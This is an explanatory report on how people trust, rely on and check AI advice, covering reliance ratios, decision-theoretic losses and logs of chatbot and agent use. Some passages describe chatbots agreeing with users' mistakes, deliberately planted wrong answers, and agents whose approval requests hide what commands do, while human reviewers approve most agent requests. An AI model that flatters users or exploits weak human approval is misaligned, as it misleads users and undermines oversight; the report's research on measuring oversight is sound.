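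The survey described AI as *informing* decisions about diagnosis, treatment and hiring, so the 72% who accept AI have not necessarily agreed to let it make decisions. Daniel's program fits that description when it suggests a ranking, but a program that sends patients to the waiting room without a nurse's involvement does not.

People's willingness to let AI decide also depends on the type of decision and whom it affects. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people were more averse to machines making moral decisions than other decisions, and trusted self-driving cars more for other people than for themselves. A useful survey question would therefore specify what the AI decides, for whom, and whether a person can reverse the decision.

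General attitudes to technology are also a poor guide to who will miss a mistake. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but say this needs more research.

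### Whether a standard should aim for more trust

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Scharowski and colleagues similarly use "warranted trust" to mean trust in a system that deserves it, and add that distrust of a bad system is also warranted. On this view, a standard should never aim simply to raise trust, because a provider can do that without improving the product. Lee and See report that a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less so with an informal one. In Li and Aral's experiment, invented references raised trust in AI search results. A certificate could also raise trust without improving the product, and Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse "trustworthy AI" labels to win trust that their products don't deserve.

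The opposing argument is that useful AI can't help people who refuse to use it. Stanton and Jensen say that meeting technical requirements won't ensure widespread adoption, and Gillespie and colleagues call trust central to sustained adoption. But the survey by Gillespie and colleagues found that many people use AI without trusting it, which weakens the argument as a general claim. The argument also assumes that wider use is desirable. Everett and colleagues point out that even if an AI graded homework as well as teachers do, whether schools should use it would still be an open question.

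The adoption argument is stronger for particular systems that people trust too little. Lee and See explain that distrust can sustain itself, because people don't use a system they distrust and so never see it work. If an old chatbot once gave Ruth bad advice, she might ignore a much better one when it correctly tells her to have her leg examined. A rule against ever trying to raise trust would therefore be too strict, but the provider should have to raise it with evidence, such as the system's past performance on similar questions.

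*Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) recommends "hopeful skepticism" instead of trust. That is a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar product, but being equally sceptical of every reply doesn't help Ruth tell which ones to follow.

Warranted trust is the better aim, but a committee can't turn it into a minimum questionnaire score, because nobody knows what a program that ranks 95% of patients correctly should score on the Jian scale. A tester could instead use simulated patients and give one group of nurses the normal program and another group a version with extra mistakes. If both groups reported the same trust after using it, their trust wouldn't reflect the program's quality.

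The tester could also ask nurses how many rankings out of 100 they expect to be right, separately for chest pain and leg pain. Unlike a trust score, these estimates have correct answers. But Daniel could get both estimates right and still accept Ruth's wrong ranking because 20 people are waiting, so the tester would also have to watch what he does.

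## Reliance: when people follow right and wrong advice

People's own reports are a weak guide to how often they follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of that variation.

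Watching people is better, but it can still mislead because it may not show whether the program changed their minds. Suppose a tester sees Daniel accept the wrong ranking for Ruth. He may have suspected a blood clot until he saw "non-urgent" on the screen. Or he may have already put her pain down to a strained muscle and would have sent her to the waiting room anyway. The hospital should look at how he uses the program if he changed his mind, and at what he knows about swollen legs if he didn't.

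### Answering before and after the advice

Experimenters can separate these cases by asking for two answers. Daniel reads a patient's notes and gives a ranking, then sees the program's ranking, then gives a final ranking. The design comes from research on how people take advice from each other, which calls the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor".

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this design to define two ratios. Daniel's first answer, the advice and his final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which his first answer and the advice agree. If he and the program both choose "urgent" and he sticks with it, nobody can tell whether he relied on the program or on himself. The other four combinations give:

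- **The switching ratio.** Among cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, this is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call it "relative AI reliance". A low value means under-reliance.
- **The holding ratio.** Among cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, this is the share in which the person keeps the right answer. They call it "relative self-reliance". A low value means over-reliance.

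Someone who scores 1 on both can tell good advice from bad every time. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this in practice, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

### How equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

Suppose Daniel takes a test with the notes of 100 patients and one yes-or-no question: does this patient need a doctor within the hour?

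| Who is right at first | Cases | What Daniel does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps his answer | 60 |
| Only the program | 20 | Switches in 16 | 16 |
| Only Daniel | 10 | Keeps his answer in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps his answer | 0 |

His switching ratio is 16 out of 20, or 0.8, and his holding ratio is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. He ends up right in 80 cases, which is ten more than he would have got right alone, but the same number as the program got right without him. With perfect discrimination, meaning that he followed the program whenever only it was right and ignored it whenever only he was, he would have been right in 90 cases, the most possible, since both got the other ten wrong.

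Suppose two colleagues take the same test and give the same first answers. Elif always switches to the program's answer, while Owen switches less often.

| | Switching ratio | Holding ratio | Final answers that match the program | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 0.8 | 0.4 | 92% | 80% |
| Elif | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 80% |
| Owen | 0.6 | 0.8 | 84% | 80% |

A standard that required 80% accuracy would pass all three. But Elif adds nothing to the program's advice, and if an update made the program worse, her accuracy would fall by the same amount. Owen would protect more patients from the program's mistakes, but he doesn't follow its advice in 8 of the 20 cases where it could have corrected his own.

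The rate of agreement with the program is no more informative. Daniel matches it in 92 cases because he agreed from the start in 70 and switched in another 22. Someone who also switched 22 times, but accepted all 20 helpful corrections and only two harmful ones, would score 88%. Someone who made the worst possible choices with the same number of switches would score 72%. A vendor that reports "nurses agree with our product 92% of the time" therefore gives almost no information about whether the nurses catch its errors.

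### What the two ratios reveal about explanations

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's advice. Half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

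Without explanations, the switching ratio was 0.30 and the holding ratio 0.72. People mostly kept their first answers, which hurt them when the AI was right and helped them when it was wrong. With explanations, the switching ratio rose to 0.39, a borderline significant difference, while the holding ratio barely changed, at 0.69. Accuracy alone showed little of how people responded to the advice, since final accuracy was 54% without explanations and 56% with them, and neither group did significantly better than before the advice.

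These ratios describe only the groups as a whole. Participants had 16 reviews each, and their first answers were right slightly more than half the time, so each person contributed only about four cases to each ratio. One lucky guess would have moved a person's score by about 25 points, so a hospital couldn't use a test this short to certify Daniel.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the switching ratio compared with explanations based only on features of the case. But they also lowered the holding ratio by 1% to 25% compared with no explanation, so people followed more of both the good advice and the bad. In a single score combining both ratios, the gain and the loss would have partly cancelled out, and the explanations might have looked harmless.

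A combined score can also make an intervention look better than it is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people didn't get better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more can raise the combined score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against reading its result as an improvement in telling right advice from wrong, but a vendor quoting only the overall gain could easily omit that warning.

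### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The ratios are based on how each decision turned out, which can be unfair. Suppose the program is right about chest pain 95 times in 100, while Daniel is right 70 times, and nothing in the notes shows when the program is likely to fail. He disagrees with it about one patient but follows its advice, which turns out to be wrong. The holding ratio counts this as over-reliance, although following the program was the sensible choice given what he knew.

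In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare a real person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. This lets them separate two ways of losing points. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions.

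For Daniel's test, the calculation goes as follows:

1. **Find how often he follows the program when they disagree.** He follows it in 22 of the 30 disagreements, or 73%. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance level.
2. **Find the baseline.** This is the score from always following the program or always following his own first answer, whichever is better. Here it is 80%.
3. **Find the benchmark.** This is the ideal decision-maker's score. It is 90% if the notes contain enough information to show who is right in every disagreement, and lower if they don't.
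4. **Find the best score at his own reliance level.** An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the program in 22 disagreements would choose the 20 where it was right and only two where it was wrong. That gives 88%.

Daniel scored 80%. He lost two points by following the program slightly too often (90 minus 88) and eight by choosing the wrong occasions to follow it (88 minus 80). Guo and colleagues call these "reliance loss" and "discrimination loss". They divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is ten points here, so his losses would be 0.2 and 0.8.

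| | Disagreements in which they follow the program | Best possible score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 22 of 30 | 88% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Elif | 30 of 30 | 80% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Owen | 14 of 30 | 84% | 6 points | 4 points |

Judging by these figures, each nurse needs different help. A general warning to be more sceptical could gain Daniel two points at most, because he mainly needs to know *which* rankings to doubt. Owen could gain more just from learning that the program is better than he thinks. Elif's discrimination loss is zero, a perfect score, because she follows the program every time and never has to discriminate. The discrimination loss should therefore always be reported with the reliance level.

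Points can stand for something other than right answers. Guo and colleagues measure losses in whatever payoff the decision has, so a hospital could count one missed emergency as heavily as ten patients seen sooner than necessary. Someone would still have to choose that weight, but the choice would be visible. The measured loss is also small when it makes little difference whose judgment someone follows. If Daniel and the program were equally likely to be right about a patient, he would lose almost nothing by following either one.

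Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, and in each case the new measure changed or added to the original conclusions. In one, people answered questions from the law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve their scores, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance was the reason. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. In every condition, participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their own guesses. Researchers can't learn much from such an experiment about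 how well people and AI complement each other.

In the third reanalysis, people had predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some had to give their own prediction before they saw the AI's, as in the judge-advisor design. This group's overall level of reliance was closer to the ideal, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. So asking for a first answer can change how much people rely on the advice. If Daniel's program normally shows its ranking as soon as he opens a patient's record, a test that requires his own answer first could make his reliance look better than it is on an ordinary night.

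Guo and colleagues' method also has practical limits. It requires the person's own answer for every case and assumes the final decision is a choice between that answer and the AI's. In most real tasks no two cases are identical, so testers have to estimate the ideal decision-maker's score, and the simplest estimate is too high because it uses hindsight. The discrimination loss also doesn't show whether Daniel misjudges the program or himself. A committee could reasonably start with the two ratios, which anyone can calculate by hand, and ask for the fuller analysis where a tester has enough data.

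### One decision, several labels

Researchers have not settled on either approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour, and sorts them by how they define it. Ten use what the review calls the traditional view, based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten use Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Two use a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

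The choice of measure can change the result a great deal. In Daniel's test the program was wrong in 20 cases, and he ended up with the wrong answer in 16 of them, so his rate of over-reliance is 80% on the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues would leave out the ten cases in which he was already wrong and count the six of the other ten in which he gave up a right answer, for a rate of 60%. His rate of under-reliance is 5% on the traditional view, because he rejected only 4 of the program's 80 right answers, but 20% on theirs.

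The labels are also inconsistent. Suppose Daniel starts out wrong, sees the right ranking and switches to it. In the traditional view this is "appropriate reliance", while Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance". In the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance", which would confuse a hospital manager who has just read that over-reliance is dangerous.

The disagreement is mostly about how to add up the same observations, which is partly good news for a standards committee. If a tester published the number of cases in each of the eight combinations, readers could calculate the traditional rates, both ratios, the agreement rate and the accuracy themselves. But if the European draft's clause on "testing for automation bias" asks only for a rate of over-reliance, providers could choose whichever definition suits their product.

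Raees and Papangelis also counted how many of the 22 studies report each measure. Accuracy is the most common, with 16. Thirteen report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance. Ten report the switching ratio and nine the holding ratio, so at least one reports the switching ratio without the holding ratio. Someone like Elif would get a perfect switching ratio. Eight studies measure agreement with the AI and eight count how often people switch, neither of which shows whether the advice was right. Such measures are probably more common in the field as a whole, since the review excluded studies that used only them.

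### What people did when the advice was wrong

In an influential experiment that predates most of this debate about definitions, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

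When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct in 20% of cases, the middle group in 25% and the most experienced in 46%. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The radiologists didn't give a rating before seeing the suggestion, so they might have made some of these mistakes anyway, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

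*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. The shortfalls were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, such as Daniel's.

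If people followed the AI more whenever it outperformed them, their average score would often rise, but never above the AI's own. If Daniel had copied Elif, he would still be at 80%, and he would have been wrong about the four patients whom only he got right.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the most discussed recent work, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Its three main experiments used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short justification.

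In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available, right answer | 71% |
| Chatbot available, wrong answer | 32% |

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Having access to it also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

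The 80% figure includes many participants who would have given the wrong answer anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with by themselves. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before the advice, but a comparison with the group that worked alone gives a rough idea of how many. People without the chatbot solved about 46 of every 100 puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved about 14 fewer when its answer was wrong and about 25 more when it was right. If nobody moved away from the advice, that amounts to a holding ratio of about 0.69 and a switching ratio of about 0.47.

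Those figures include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the holding ratio among people who did was probably lower. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that wrong advice does real damage than that four in five people stop thinking. People also overrode wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so at least some were checking the answers.

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. This group followed 67% of the chatbot's right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, compared with 80% and 75% for people without the time limit. The difference in selectivity between the groups could be due to chance, but the hurried group showed no sign of being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a concern for people who work under time pressure, such as nurses with many patients waiting.

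In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned money for right answers and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of the right advice. Since they did better on both, they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. It would be hard to give Daniel the same feedback, because he may never hear what happened to a patient he sent to the waiting room.

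### Giving up "I don't know"

Daniel and the radiologists had to give an answer. At home, people can decide that they don't know enough to answer, and none of the measures so far accounts for this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that an AI trained mostly on text was unlikely to know, and the model they used was nearly always wrong.

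In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a replication with pre-written wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence. People with access to the AI got 10% of the questions right, and their confidence averaged 76 out of 100, while people without it got 28% right and averaged 30.

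Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked the AI less often and got more answers right. With a reminder of the stakes before every question, people with AI answered "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without AI did so 41% of the time. Whether people asked for the advice also made little difference. When it appeared automatically, as summaries now do in many search engines, and no money was at stake, people answered "I don't know" only 1% of the time.

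Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the effect, because the advice was usually wrong. This goes too far, because the researchers had chosen questions that the AI would get wrong, and people who were used to chatbots being right about films had good reason to expect a right answer. Under Guo and colleagues' approach, a decision-maker with that expectation might reasonably have followed the advice. The rise in confidence is harder to justify, at least for such obscure details.

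### Whether better models make the problem smaller

Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make GPT-4o, an older model, give wrong answers to their puzzles. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such puzzles, but they would have given the same wrong answers under the same instructions. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often they get them. In work from July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different model, questions and participants. They also tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so people using those models would have been misled less often. Neither set of experiments measures how often wrong advice misleads people who use today's products for their own purposes.

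*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring overreliance becomes more necessary as models improve, because their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect. That is plausible, and such errors would lower the holding ratio even as their number fell.

There is a good argument against setting a fixed minimum for the holding ratio. If the program were right about 990 patients in 1,000, and neither Daniel nor anyone else could tell which ten it had got wrong, his patients would be better off if he accepted every ranking, even though his holding ratio would then be zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors that are truly random. In that case, a fixed minimum would push nurses to overrule a program that is nearly always right, and they would do more harm than good.

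But the argument depends on the errors being undetectable, and many aren't. A program that has no record of Ruth's flight will miss her clot, but Daniel can learn about the flight by asking her. A tester should therefore separate errors that a competent person could catch with the available information from errors that nobody could catch. If nearly all of a program's errors are undetectable, a nurse who reviews every ranking adds very little safety, and the hospital shouldn't count him as a safeguard.

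### Why chatbot answers don't fit the measures

Most of the assumptions behind the ratios don't hold in Ruth's conversation with the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the usual measures come from systems that give one label, such as "fake" or "urgent", which a person accepts or rejects. The few studies of reliance on language models mostly keep this format, asking people whether a factual statement is true. Real conversations differ in at least three ways.

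**A conversation has no single moment of advice.** Ruth may go back and forth with the chatbot for ten minutes, and its early replies may affect what she asks next. She may have had no first answer, which could be why she asked. The advice may also depend on her opinion. If she writes that she probably just walked too much on holiday, a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may tell her that she is right. If she is wrong, a judge-advisor experiment would count this as a case where both were wrong from the start, so the ratios would leave it out and miss that the chatbot had adopted her mistake.

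**A reply can be partly right.** Suppose the chatbot correctly tells Ruth to have her leg examined today, but also suggests massaging her calf in the meantime, which is unwise if she may have a clot. If she does both, she has followed right and wrong advice from the same reply. A tester who records only whether she "followed the reply" would miss this.

**Some questions have no right answer.** People ask chatbots whether to leave a job or a partner, and testers have no answer key for such questions. Calculating either the ratios or the decision-theoretic losses requires one, or at least an agreed way to score the result.

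For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text ends up in the final version, for instance by counting edits. This measures reliance but not whether it was appropriate, since a nurse who copies a perfect discharge letter word for word relies on it completely and has done nothing wrong. They also suggest tracking influence from one turn to the next, recording whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, and planting errors in controlled studies. This last method is closest to the older experiments, because the tester knows which parts of the text are wrong.

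Their most ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome. Relying on a chatbot counts as appropriate if the person gets the result they wanted, and as over-reliance if they don't. This requires no answer key and could cover advice whose effects take weeks to appear. But like any measure based on outcomes, it is affected by luck. Ruth's reliance on the wrong reply would count as appropriate if she turned out to have only a strained muscle. Averaging over many users would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of a clinic that is always short of scanners.

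For health and other factual questions, a tester can keep much of the older approach by dividing a reply into separate instructions. "Have the leg examined today" and "massage the calf" can each be right or wrong, and the tester can ask people beforehand whether they would do either. Where asking first would spoil the conversation, a comparison group can replace the missing first answers, as in the estimate from Shaw and Nave's data. This gives the net effect on a group, but not how any one person's answers changed. A standard could start with factual questions and leave advice about jobs and partners until someone can say what a wrong answer would be.

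## Response: checking, acting on and approving outputs

A test of reliance compares people's decisions before and after advice, or with and without it. Between reading the reply and deciding, Ruth might open a link, ask the chatbot whether it is sure, or ring her daughter. These are response behaviours, which an observer can record without asking her what she thinks.

### The acts a tester can observe

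| Act | Example | What the act alone doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a source | Ruth opens the page that the chatbot cites | Whether the page supports the reply |
| Asking again | Ruth asks the chatbot if it is sure, or tries another one | Whether the second answer has any better basis |
| Editing | Daniel corrects a letter that an AI drafted | Whether he read the parts he left alone |
| Acting | Ruth goes to the clinic | Whether she would have gone anyway |
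| Approving a step | Daniel lets an agent book a scan | Whether he knew what he was approving |
| Delegating the task | Daniel has an agent arrange all the follow-up appointments | Whether he looks at the result |

Agents, which carry out tasks themselves, give people more ways to be involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the work, stepping in, inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) group such practices into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. A rule that requires a "human in the loop" could mean any of these.

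Response differs from reliance because people can check an answer and still follow a wrong one. If Ruth asks the chatbot whether it is sure that she has a muscle strain, and it says yes, she has checked but is no safer. People can also sensibly follow an answer without checking it. Checking does not always mean distrust, and *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the common assumption that people check a system more the less they trust it. Daniel may routinely recalculate every child's dose, including doses from a calculator that has never given him a wrong one.

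### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and effort, so it makes sense only if it saves more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. A person should check when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose Ruth reads in a chatbot's answer that the pharmacy closes at eight. She thinks there is a 5% chance that this is wrong, in which case she would waste a half-hour trip. Ringing the pharmacy would take three minutes. The expected loss from going without ringing is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, which is less time than the call would take, so she should go. If the trip took two hours, the expected loss would be six minutes, so she should ring first.

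Her leg is different because a missed clot could kill her. Suppose calling a nurse would take 20 minutes and she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the reassuring reply is wrong. The call is worthwhile if a mistake would be worse for her than losing 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

This version assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share *d* of errors, the left side becomes *p* × *d* × *L*. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) develops a fuller model, in which more thorough checks find more errors but take more effort, and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task.

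People seem to decide whether to check an AI output roughly by weighing the difficulty of checking against the likelihood and seriousness of a mistake. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when its output is hard to check. In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant described checking more when a mistake would matter more and when the answer seemed illogical. The mental effort of checking matters too. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, an analysis of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

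Providers can change *c*, for example by linking to the right paragraph, which makes checking easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points out that an explanation may not help, because it can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. The ease of checking also depends on the setting. Ruth can search for a second opinion in a minute, but Daniel often has no independent way to test a ranking while the patient is standing in front of him.

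### Where the rule breaks down

**People rarely know the error rate.** Ruth's 1% was a guess. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so her guess is likely to be poor when she needs it. She can improve it only by checking some answers. If she stops because the chatbot has been reliable, she won't notice when an update makes it worse. Occasional checks are therefore useful for tracking the error rate as well as for catching individual errors.

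**The person who checks may not bear the loss.** When Daniel accepts a wrong ranking, he saves a minute, but Ruth spends the evening in the waiting room with a clot. If he considers only the consequences for himself, he will check too little. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* allows for this by giving the worker and the institution separate payoffs. Penalties can move part of the loss to the person who could have checked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, a US court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI. But checking can also harm others, since each extra minute Daniel spends on Ruth delays everyone behind her by a minute.

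**Some checks can't reveal the error.** In that case *d* is zero, and the check is worthless even if it takes no effort. Ruth might open a cited page on calf strains and find that it matches the chatbot's answer. The page is accurate, but it has nothing to do with her flight. The same problem arises when agents ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files, and attributed 31 of them partly to approval requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, so someone could read the request carefully and still wrongly approve it.

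### How often people question a chatbot

Logs of real conversations are better evidence than people's own accounts, though they depend on how researchers sort the messages. The largest set comes from Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, who studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. A language model labelled each message:

- **checking**, if the user asked for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
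- **challenging**, if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction
- **accepting**, if the user carried on without doing either
- **not qualifying**, if there was no checkable claim or the user's message didn't clearly respond to it

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying answers. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels in samples of 200 each. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

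How often users checked or challenged answers varied widely between conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying answers, users checked or challenged at least 70% of those answers. That tenth included 14% of conversations about technical help and 5% of those about writing. This roughly fits the cost rule, since users can often see at once that a technical fix hasn't worked.

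The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai site during one week in January. It included only conversations with several exchanges. Classifiers built on the company's own model recorded whether each of 11 behaviours appeared anywhere in a conversation.

| What the user did | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Refined the output over several turns | 85.7% |
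| Noticed that the AI might be missing context | 20.3% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% |
| Checked facts that mattered | 8.7% |

Most of these users wanted changes to the output, but few asked whether it was true. The 8.7% looks hard to reconcile with Biswas and Lin's 28.7%, particularly since a conversation offers several chances to check and a single message offers only one. The users and products differ, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap. Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?" and any correction, while Anthropic's last category covers only facts. Under a standard that left "the verification rate" undefined, two providers could report 9% and 29% for much the same behaviour.

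About one conversation in eight produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, but checked facts in 5.5% of them, compared with 9.2% of the others. They also questioned the reasoning and noticed missing context less often. Anthropic suggests that users may check polished work less because it looks finished. It adds that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, and that users may test them elsewhere, for example by running the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study of 22 professional data analysts that fits the first explanation. The analysts started by checking what the tool had done, and asked whether the result made sense only once something looked wrong.

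Neither set of logs captures checks outside the chat. If Ruth asks her daughter, or looks up her symptoms in another window, Biswas and Lin's method records her as accepting the reply. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found such checks in a sample of Reddit posts about legal advice from AI, of which 9.8% described putting the question to several models and about 19.6% described taking a chatbot's answer to Reddit. People who post on Reddit about an AI's answer are more likely than most to seek a second opinion, so these figures aren't estimates for users in general.

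People report much more checking than the logs show. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% said they always verify a model's output, and another 51% said they do so selectively. Some of the difference must come from checks outside the chat. It is still hard to believe that more than a third of people check everything, and a tester shouldn't accept such answers in place of a record.

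Even a perfect record of checking wouldn't show whether people check enough, because that depends on which answers are wrong, and neither Biswas and Lin nor Anthropic determined this. A checking rate of 28.7% would be more than necessary for a chatbot that is nearly always right about trivia, but far too low for one that gives bad advice about swollen legs.

### Approving what an agent does next

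An agent that stops to ask permission creates a much clearer record, because the user has to click something. The best published figures come from Anthropic and concern its own programming agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

Careful reviewers could also approve 97% of requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is more suggestive of carelessness, because it shows that people do push back when they can compare an output with their own goals. However, users may have rejected some plans only because they wanted something else.

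Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who had got through 50 requests by then may have been clicking quickly from the start. These flaws could explain part of the result, but they would have to be very large for the true refusal rate to be reassuring.

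People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code logs from late 2025 and early 2026. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share was over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

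People who review finished work can also become more likely to approve it over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

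| | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions without approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% | 9% |
| Reviews that approve an agent's code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments per review of an agent's code | 1.01 | 0.79 |

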